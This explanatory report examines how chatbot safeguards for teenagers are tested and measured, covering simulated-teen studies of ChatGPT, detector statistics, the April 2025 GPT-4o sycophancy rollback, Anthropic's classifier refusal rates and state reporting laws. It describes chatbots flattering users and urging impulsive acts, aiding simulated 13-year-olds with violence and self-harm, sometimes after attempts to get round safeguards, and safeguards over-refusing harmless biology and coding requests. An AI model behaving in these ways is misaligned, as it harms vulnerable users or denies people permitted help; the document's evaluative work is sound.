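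Four alerts arrived during the longer tests of crisis referrals. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, from an account that had sent 990 prompts over several weeks. The other two came after the launch, each within an hour of testing on its topic, from an account that sent 450 prompts. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager says.

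That is possible, but the two sets of accounts differed in other ways. After reading the draft, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The group checked and found that some of its new accounts had been linked that long and others hadn't, but it did not say how many of each. By the rule for perfect scores, no alerts from 13 accounts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 21%. If only five had been linked long enough, the limit would be about 45%.

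OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders in August, but they weren't available until 10 September, so no earlier conversation could have triggered one, whatever the account's history. At least some testing on free accounts came later, since a screenshot from one is dated 17 September. All four alerts also came from paid accounts, while all the new accounts were free.

The older accounts also had more chances to trigger an alert. After the launch, one account received two alerts after sending 251 prompts that called for a crisis resource. If each of the 607 prompts on the new accounts had the same chance of triggering an alert, the testers should have seen about five alerts, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. But if only a quarter of those prompts came from accounts with active links, the expected number falls to about one, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 30%.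 These figures are rough because prompts in the same conversation aren't independent.

The dates don't fit the history explanation very well either. One of the later alerts is dated 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began. That account can't have had weeks of sensitive conversations by then unless the testers had been using it earlier. The other alert is dated 11 September, the day after eating-disorder alerts became available.

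Human reviewers could also have caused the difference. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that they check all flagged content before OpenAI notifies a parent. The detector may have flagged some of the new accounts, and a reviewer may have decided that the conversations looked staged. The testers would see no parent notification whether the detector missed a conversation or a reviewer dismissed it.

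The test can't rule out that severity matters, because every conversation on the new accounts was explicit and there were no milder ones to compare them with.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main explanation was the linking delay. In a statement printed in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), the company suggested that most of the testing may have fallen within that delay. It also told Engadget that a technical issue might have delayed the alerts.

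The first objection is reasonable but limited. OpenAI should be able to check its own records, and it could have said how many of the accounts had active links and whether its systems flagged any. The objection also doesn't apply to the missed crisis referrals, since a chatbot can name a hotline whether or not a parent has linked an account.

Common Sense Media stood by its findings. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the group had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. That is hard to reconcile with its own report, which notes that some features became available more than four weeks after the announcement. A tester should ask the company to confirm in writing whether each feature has launched.

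OpenAI mentioned the three-hour wait on its help page only after the testing, so parents who linked their accounts in August had little reason to expect a delay. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, which describes tests with a simulated teen account, also lists delayed enforcement as a concern.

Both sides have a stake in the results. Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law, a California law with requirements on crisis referrals and parental alerts. Common Sense Media also receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Detailed account records would let readers rely less on either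 side's claims.

### A test that could settle it

A follow-up test could separate the effects of linking time, history and severity by varying one at a time. The testers would open all the accounts in the same week, with the same registered age and subscription, and randomly assign them to six groups. For three weeks, they would use some accounts to discuss sensitive topics, use others only for homework questions, and leave the rest unused. They would then link a parent to every account, wait either one hour or 24 hours, and hold a scripted conversation.

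The last three columns show which groups should produce alerts under three possible explanations. Under the first, an active link and a severe disclosure are enough. Under the second, only a history of sensitive conversations matters. Under the third, an alert needs the link, the disclosure and the history.

| Group | History | Time since linking | Disclosure | Link and severity | History only | All three |
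|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 hour | Explicit | No | No | No |
| B | None | 24 hours | Explicit | Yes | No | No |
| C | Sensitive | 1 hour | Explicit | No | Yes | No |
| D | Sensitive | 24 hours | Explicit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | Homework | 24 hours | Explicit | Yes | No | No |
| F | Sensitive | 24 hours | Mild | No | Yes | No |

Comparing groups A and B tests the effect of linking time, B and D the effect of history, and D and F the effect of severity. Group E represents a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months without mentioning a crisis. Common Sense Media suggested that such a teenager may be no better protected than someone with a new account, but its alert test included no such accounts.

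With 120 accounts, 20 in each group, the testers would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 10% and 60%, but they would need many more to detect a small one. They should also wait at least a week for alerts, since one of the earlier ones took three days. They could repeat groups B and D with paid accounts to find out whether paying matters.

Each conversation flagged in a test like this takes up the time of reviewers who also handle real emergencies, and OpenAI says it may share information with emergency responders as well as parents. The testers therefore need a way to call off a response quickly. If they gave OpenAI the list of accounts in advance, the company could treat those accounts differently. The testers could instead leave the list with an independent third party whom OpenAI could contact before involving emergency services.

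Afterwards OpenAI could report, for each account, whether the link was active, whether the detector flagged the conversation and whether a reviewer rejected it. The testers could then see whether the detector had missed a conversation or an overcautious reviewer had rejected it, which they couldn't learn by adding more accounts.

### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, also uses simulated teenagers. It compared ten chatbots with CNN in December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked for help that a would-be attacker might want.

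On average, the chatbots enabled violence about three quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Results varied widely by chatbot. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged the user in only about 5% of theirs on average.

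This design suits someone choosing between products, because all ten were tested with the same kind of user in the same month. The differences at the extremes are too large for small details of the method to explain, although Gizmodo thought the study was limited in scope and statistical rigour. But the test was already three months old when the results were published, and companies may have updated their chatbots in the meantime.

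The results also can't show how much extra protection a chatbot gives teenagers, because Claude might refuse an adult just as often. To measure the effect of the teen protections, testers would need to send the same questions from adult accounts. They would also need to send harmless questions about history or current events to measure false alarms.

### CCDH's test of ChatGPT's teen protections

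CCDH published another report on ChatGPT, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. CCDH opened four accounts with a 13-year-old's date of birth, in Ireland, the United States, Britain and Canada, and linked each one to a parent's account in the same country. Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente* reports that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to about 41% of questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers included attempts to get round the safeguards.

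A rise like this can come partly from trying more often. Suppose the 82% counts every question that received a harmful answer on at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, three attempts would succeed at least once

1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79

or 79% of the time, even if the rewording made no difference. Testers can check for this by repeating the original question, unchanged, as many times as they try other versions. A determined teenager can also ask three times, so the higher figure would still describe a real risk, but a developer would need to know whether to fix the response to disguised requests or the inconsistency of the answers.

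CCDH's findings look very different from Common Sense Media's. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and that it failed mainly in referrals. The two groups asked different questions, and CCDH defined harm broadly, as any information that could facilitate the dangerous behaviour or any answer that presented it as positive or normal. An answer containing such information counted as harmful even if it included a warning or a crisis panel. The rule is defensible because a teenager can ignore the warning, but it makes CCDH's 41% hard to compare with other figures. The two groups could find out how much of the disagreement comes from scoring by exchanging transcripts and scoring each other's.

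A comparison with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's own earlier report, *Fake friend* (2025), would also be misleading. Researchers held conversations on accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, but the headline figure of 53% harmful responses came from prompts sent through OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to reach a model directly. A fall from 53% to 41% would therefore combine a change in the product with the switch from the API to teen accounts.

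The two groups had similar findings on parental alerts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays CCDH's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This would count against OpenAI's explanation for the earlier missing alerts if CCDH's accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Otherwise, it would only repeat the same problem.

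OpenAI said that it was reviewing the results but that CCDH's method did not reflect typical real-world use. It had made the same objection to the triage study of ChatGPT Health. The objection is a good reason not to read 41% as the share of bad answers that real teenagers get. But it doesn't excuse the harmful answers ChatGPT gave to accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a parent linked, and even a test with four accounts can prove that a safeguard sometimes fails.

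### What simulated teenagers can show

Simulated teenagers are most useful for showing how a product responds to a known message on a known account. They are much less useful for estimating how many real teenagers it harms or protects. Few 13-year-olds would discuss a dozen clinical conditions over a few weeks, as Common Sense Media's longest-running accounts did, and few would open a new account and disclose a crisis within minutes. Real teenagers may instead hint at a crisis, joke about it or stop replying.

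This difference matters more when a safeguard depends on a person's behaviour over time. OpenAI estimates users' ages from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times they are active and how old their account is. Common Sense Media tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, the testers sent 982 prompts and said outright that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched on the teen protections. The test shows that a plain statement of age, with a week of supporting evidence, may not be enough, but it doesn't measure how often the system recognises a real 13-year-old after six months of use.

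The parents in these tests are simulated too. Neither of the alerts that Common Sense Media received after the launch gave the time of the conversation, so a real parent might not know whether their child was in danger now or had been the previous evening. An experiment with real parents could show what they would do after receiving such an alert. Trial accounts also can't show how many families link their accounts, and OpenAI has no parent to alert unless they do.

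Testers may also make a safeguard look useless because they have no reason to accept its help. ChatGPT for Teens has a reminder that suggests step-by-step tutoring when a student seems to want a finished assignment. With tutoring switched off at the start, the reminder appeared in 91% of Common Sense Media's 80 runs, and ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. The testers were trying to get finished assignments, but some real students might accept the tutoring. If a third of them did, the reminder would be useful, but tests with trial accounts would still show all 80 assignments completed.

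## Measuring the safeguard in everyday traffic

A company can see how real users respond to its safeguards. OpenAI could count how many students accept the tutoring that Common Sense Media's testers had no reason to accept. The developer of the crisis referral can count how often the referral appears in production traffic and how many people tap the helpline number. Companies have five main ways to learn from such traffic.

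| Method | What it shows about cause | What it shows about harm |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test: randomly chosen users get the new version | Whether the new version changed what users did | Harms that the company measures and that are common enough to count |
| Holdback: a random group stays on the old version for months | Whether the effect lasts | Slow harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot |
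| Staged release: a few users first, then more | Little, unless the company picks the first users at random | Serious failures, before they reach everyone |
| Sampled review: people or automated graders read some conversations | Little by itself | How often replies are bad, and in what way |
| Complaints and incident reports | Sometimes the cause of a single failure | Harms that nobody expected, but not how common they are |

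In an A/B test, the developer should assign versions by user rather than by conversation, because the product's memory could carry one version's effects into a conversation with the other. Both groups should also use the product on the same dates, since the underlying model may change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in August 2025 and again in October. The August model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and the October model showed about the reverse.

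A/B tests can easily miss harm to a small group. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 100,000 users on each version, about 70 people on each version would show these signs. Even if the new version upset all 70, the share of satisfied users would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. The developer has to look at those users separately, which requires a detector for these signs.

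### Finding rare conversations

OpenAI also estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, 10 million messages contain 1,000 with such signs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

0.90 × 1,000 = 900 real cases

0.001 × 9,999,000 ≈ 10,000 false ones

Only about 8% of the flagged messages are correctly flagged. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its own measurements because a stricter detector would miss too many unsafe conversations.

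If the developer counted every flagged message as an emergency, it would overestimate the number of emergencies elevenfold. The correction for grader errors works here too, but only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Suppose it believes the rate is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%. The detector then flags about 11,900 messages, and the corrected estimate of the share that are emergencies is 0.021%, more than twice the true share.

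To measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, experts would have to check nearly 400,000 harmless messages. Reading 1,000 of the flagged messages would take far less work. They would find about 83 real cases, and the developer could then estimate that the detector had caught between about 700 and 1,100 in total.

The 100 emergencies that the detector missed are harder to find because they are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged messages. Somebody who read 10,000 of those messages at random would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one of the emergencies. The developer could concentrate on messages that the detector almost flagged, or on other messages from people it had flagged before, but would still miss people whose danger the detector never picks up at all.

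A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If reviewers keep 90% of the 900 real cases and 5% of the 10,000 false ones, 810 real cases and 500 false ones remain, so 62% of the remaining cases are real. However, the whole system now catches 81% of emergencies instead of 90%.

The same danger can sound negligible or alarming depending on whether a company counts messages or people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.07% of that would be 350,000 people a week. OpenAI's two estimates for suicide also differ in which signs they count. Its figure of 0.15% of weekly users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

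### When the detector changes

A company can report a lower rate of bad replies after changing only its detector. Suppose a chatbot like ChatGPT gives bad replies to 90 of the 900 real cases above and acceptable replies to all the false ones. The failure rate among the 10,900 flagged messages is 0.8%. If the company then broadens the detector so that it flags 20,000 harmless messages and the same 900 real cases, the failure rate falls to 0.4%, even though the chatbot's replies haven't changed.

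The rate also falls if a detector stops finding the conversations the model handles worst. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 people in danger say so outright and 400 only hint at it. The model gives bad replies to 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, so its true failure rate is 15%.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outright disclosures found | 540 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Hints found | 200 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
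| Bad replies among the cases found | 87 of 740 | 39 of 580 |
| Reported failure rate | 11.8% | 6.7% |

The developer could announce a 43% reduction in bad replies when the only change is that it no longer detects 160 people who hinted at danger.

To avoid this, the developer should run the same detector on conversations from both versions. The detector should judge only what the user wrote before the model replied. If it also reads the replies, a version that never mentions suicide might have fewer conversations flagged just because the word appears less often.

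The 65% to 80% reductions that OpenAI estimated for October 2025 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it found the conversations from each version. OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with these because its tools will change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An accurate measurement is little help if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

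OpenAI had run the update through test sets on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff had also talked with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. In such tests, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people use the product.

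The model generally did well on the test sets, especially those about behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts.

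OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A slower release might have exposed far fewer people, since everyone had the update before OpenAI recognised the problem.

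The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching the sycophancy. The update trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses the same kind of rating to judge A/B tests. The training had therefore pushed the model towards answers that would do well in the test. Users may well give a thumbs up to an answer that calls their reckless plan brilliant. OpenAI believes that training on ratings and other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

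In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery that people tire of. But a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is gradually replacing their friends, so long-term satisfaction doesn't measure safety either.

In its later account, OpenAI promised more useful changes. It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates.

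Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its expert testers. That seems right in this case, but a company that blocked every update someone found slightly off would block many good ones. OpenAI could have asked the testers what bothered them, then had other people compare a few hundred pairs of old and new replies for that fault, without knowing which was which. This might have taken a day or two.

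*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an outside study, found that in ChatGPT the later GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI's new release process caused the improvement.

### False alarms in traffic

Anthropic has published unusually specific figures on false alarms. It protects some of its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless requests. The next version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, wrongful refusals per 10 million harmless requests would fall from 38,000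 to 5,000, a drop of 87%.

The improvement comes partly from checking in two stages. A lightweight check screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user.

The 87% is less certain than it looks because Anthropic reported, when it introduced the first version, that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The true increase could have been close to zero. A low average can also hide frequent wrongful refusals for a few people. If all the wrongful refusals were among the 1% of requests about biology or chemistry, the classifiers would block 5% of those requests.

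Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, put a much heavier burden on biologists. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, which it calls a fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's statement that its safeguards triggered fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have run into them constantly.

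This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because one counts sessions, which may contain many requests, and the other counts single requests. The rate also depends on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cybersecurity safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, would intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of that drop may only reverse an earlier rise, since Anthropic had warned that a new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often.

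Both percentages measure reductions that include correct fallbacks and interventions as well as false alarms. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally responds to harmful requests, but a reader would need the miss rates before and after the update to know whether the 85% reduction came with more misses.

Complaints are a poor way to count false alarms, particularly if users can't tell that a safeguard has acted. Fable 5 originally had an invisible safeguard against using it to develop other advanced language models. Anthropic said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false alarms. After criticism, it apologised and made the safeguard visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. A rise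 in complaints after the change could mean that the safeguard had become less accurate, or only that people had begun to notice it.

### After the conversation ends

If somebody sees the crisis referral and stops writing, the developer can't tell whether they rang the helpline, went to bed, opened another chatbot or hurt themselves. Taps on the number are only a rough guide to helpline use, because someone may tap it and hang up, or dial it from a different phone.

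People who leave can distort figures from live traffic, as they can in an experiment. Suppose 1,000 people in danger use the chatbot each week, and a more insistent referral drives 400 of them to a chatbot that makes no referrals. The developer would see 40% fewer conversations with people in danger and could take this for progress, without knowing what the other chatbot told the 400 who left.

If the developer can count contacts with the helpline, an A/B test that counts everyone assigned to each version would show whether fewer people were getting help. The developer could ask the helpline to set up a separate number for each version and report how many calls each number receives, without identifying callers. It could also ask users for permission to contact them a few weeks later. Those who reply may be doing better than those who don't, so the developer should report how many didn't reply.

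### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots in the state to report annually to its Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. They must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data on its website. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), this definition may include general-purpose assistants.

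The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. If the detector in the earlier example triggered a referral for every message it flagged, the company would report about 10,900 referrals, 10,000 of them unnecessary. A perfect detector would produce 1,000. The number could also rise because the product gained users or because more users were in distress. The law limits the report to the required information, so companies can't explain the number there, but they could publish their miss rates elsewhere.

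The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for similar users.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more useful data. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies would have reported how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Comparing the first number with the number of referrals would have shown roughly how often the chatbot responded to the danger it detected. At least some of the cases in the second count would have been failures by the product. The California Assembly analysis of July 2025 also describes regular outside audits. Lawmakers removed these requirements before the bill passed.

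Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in 2026, which take effect in January 2027. Gluck's comparison shows that both also make companies publish the number of referrals. Oregon's narrower definition covers only chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional subjects and keep up a personal conversation. A general-purpose assistant might therefore have to report in California but not in Oregon.

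California has since gone further with Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking with ChatGPT. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents' lawsuit alleges the chatbot gave him information about the method he used. Judging by the list of changed sections in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the new law leaves the referral count in place.

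Companies will have to assess the risks of chatbots that children can use before they release a new or substantially changed version. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) says the assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each harm the law covers. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* says companies must also test, by January 2028, whether a representative sample of children and parents can find, understand and use the safety features. They must repeat the test every two years, and independent audits begin by January 2029.

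Companies must also let outsiders report incidents to them, and the state's Attorney General must set up a separate reporting system by January 2028. Parents, teachers and doctors may know what happened after a conversation, which the company can't learn from its traffic. But they can only report a chatbot's part in it if they know about the conversation, and many families may never see it. If a company warns a parent of an imminent threat, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Investigators could then check whether the safeguard missed the danger or offered help that the child didn't take.
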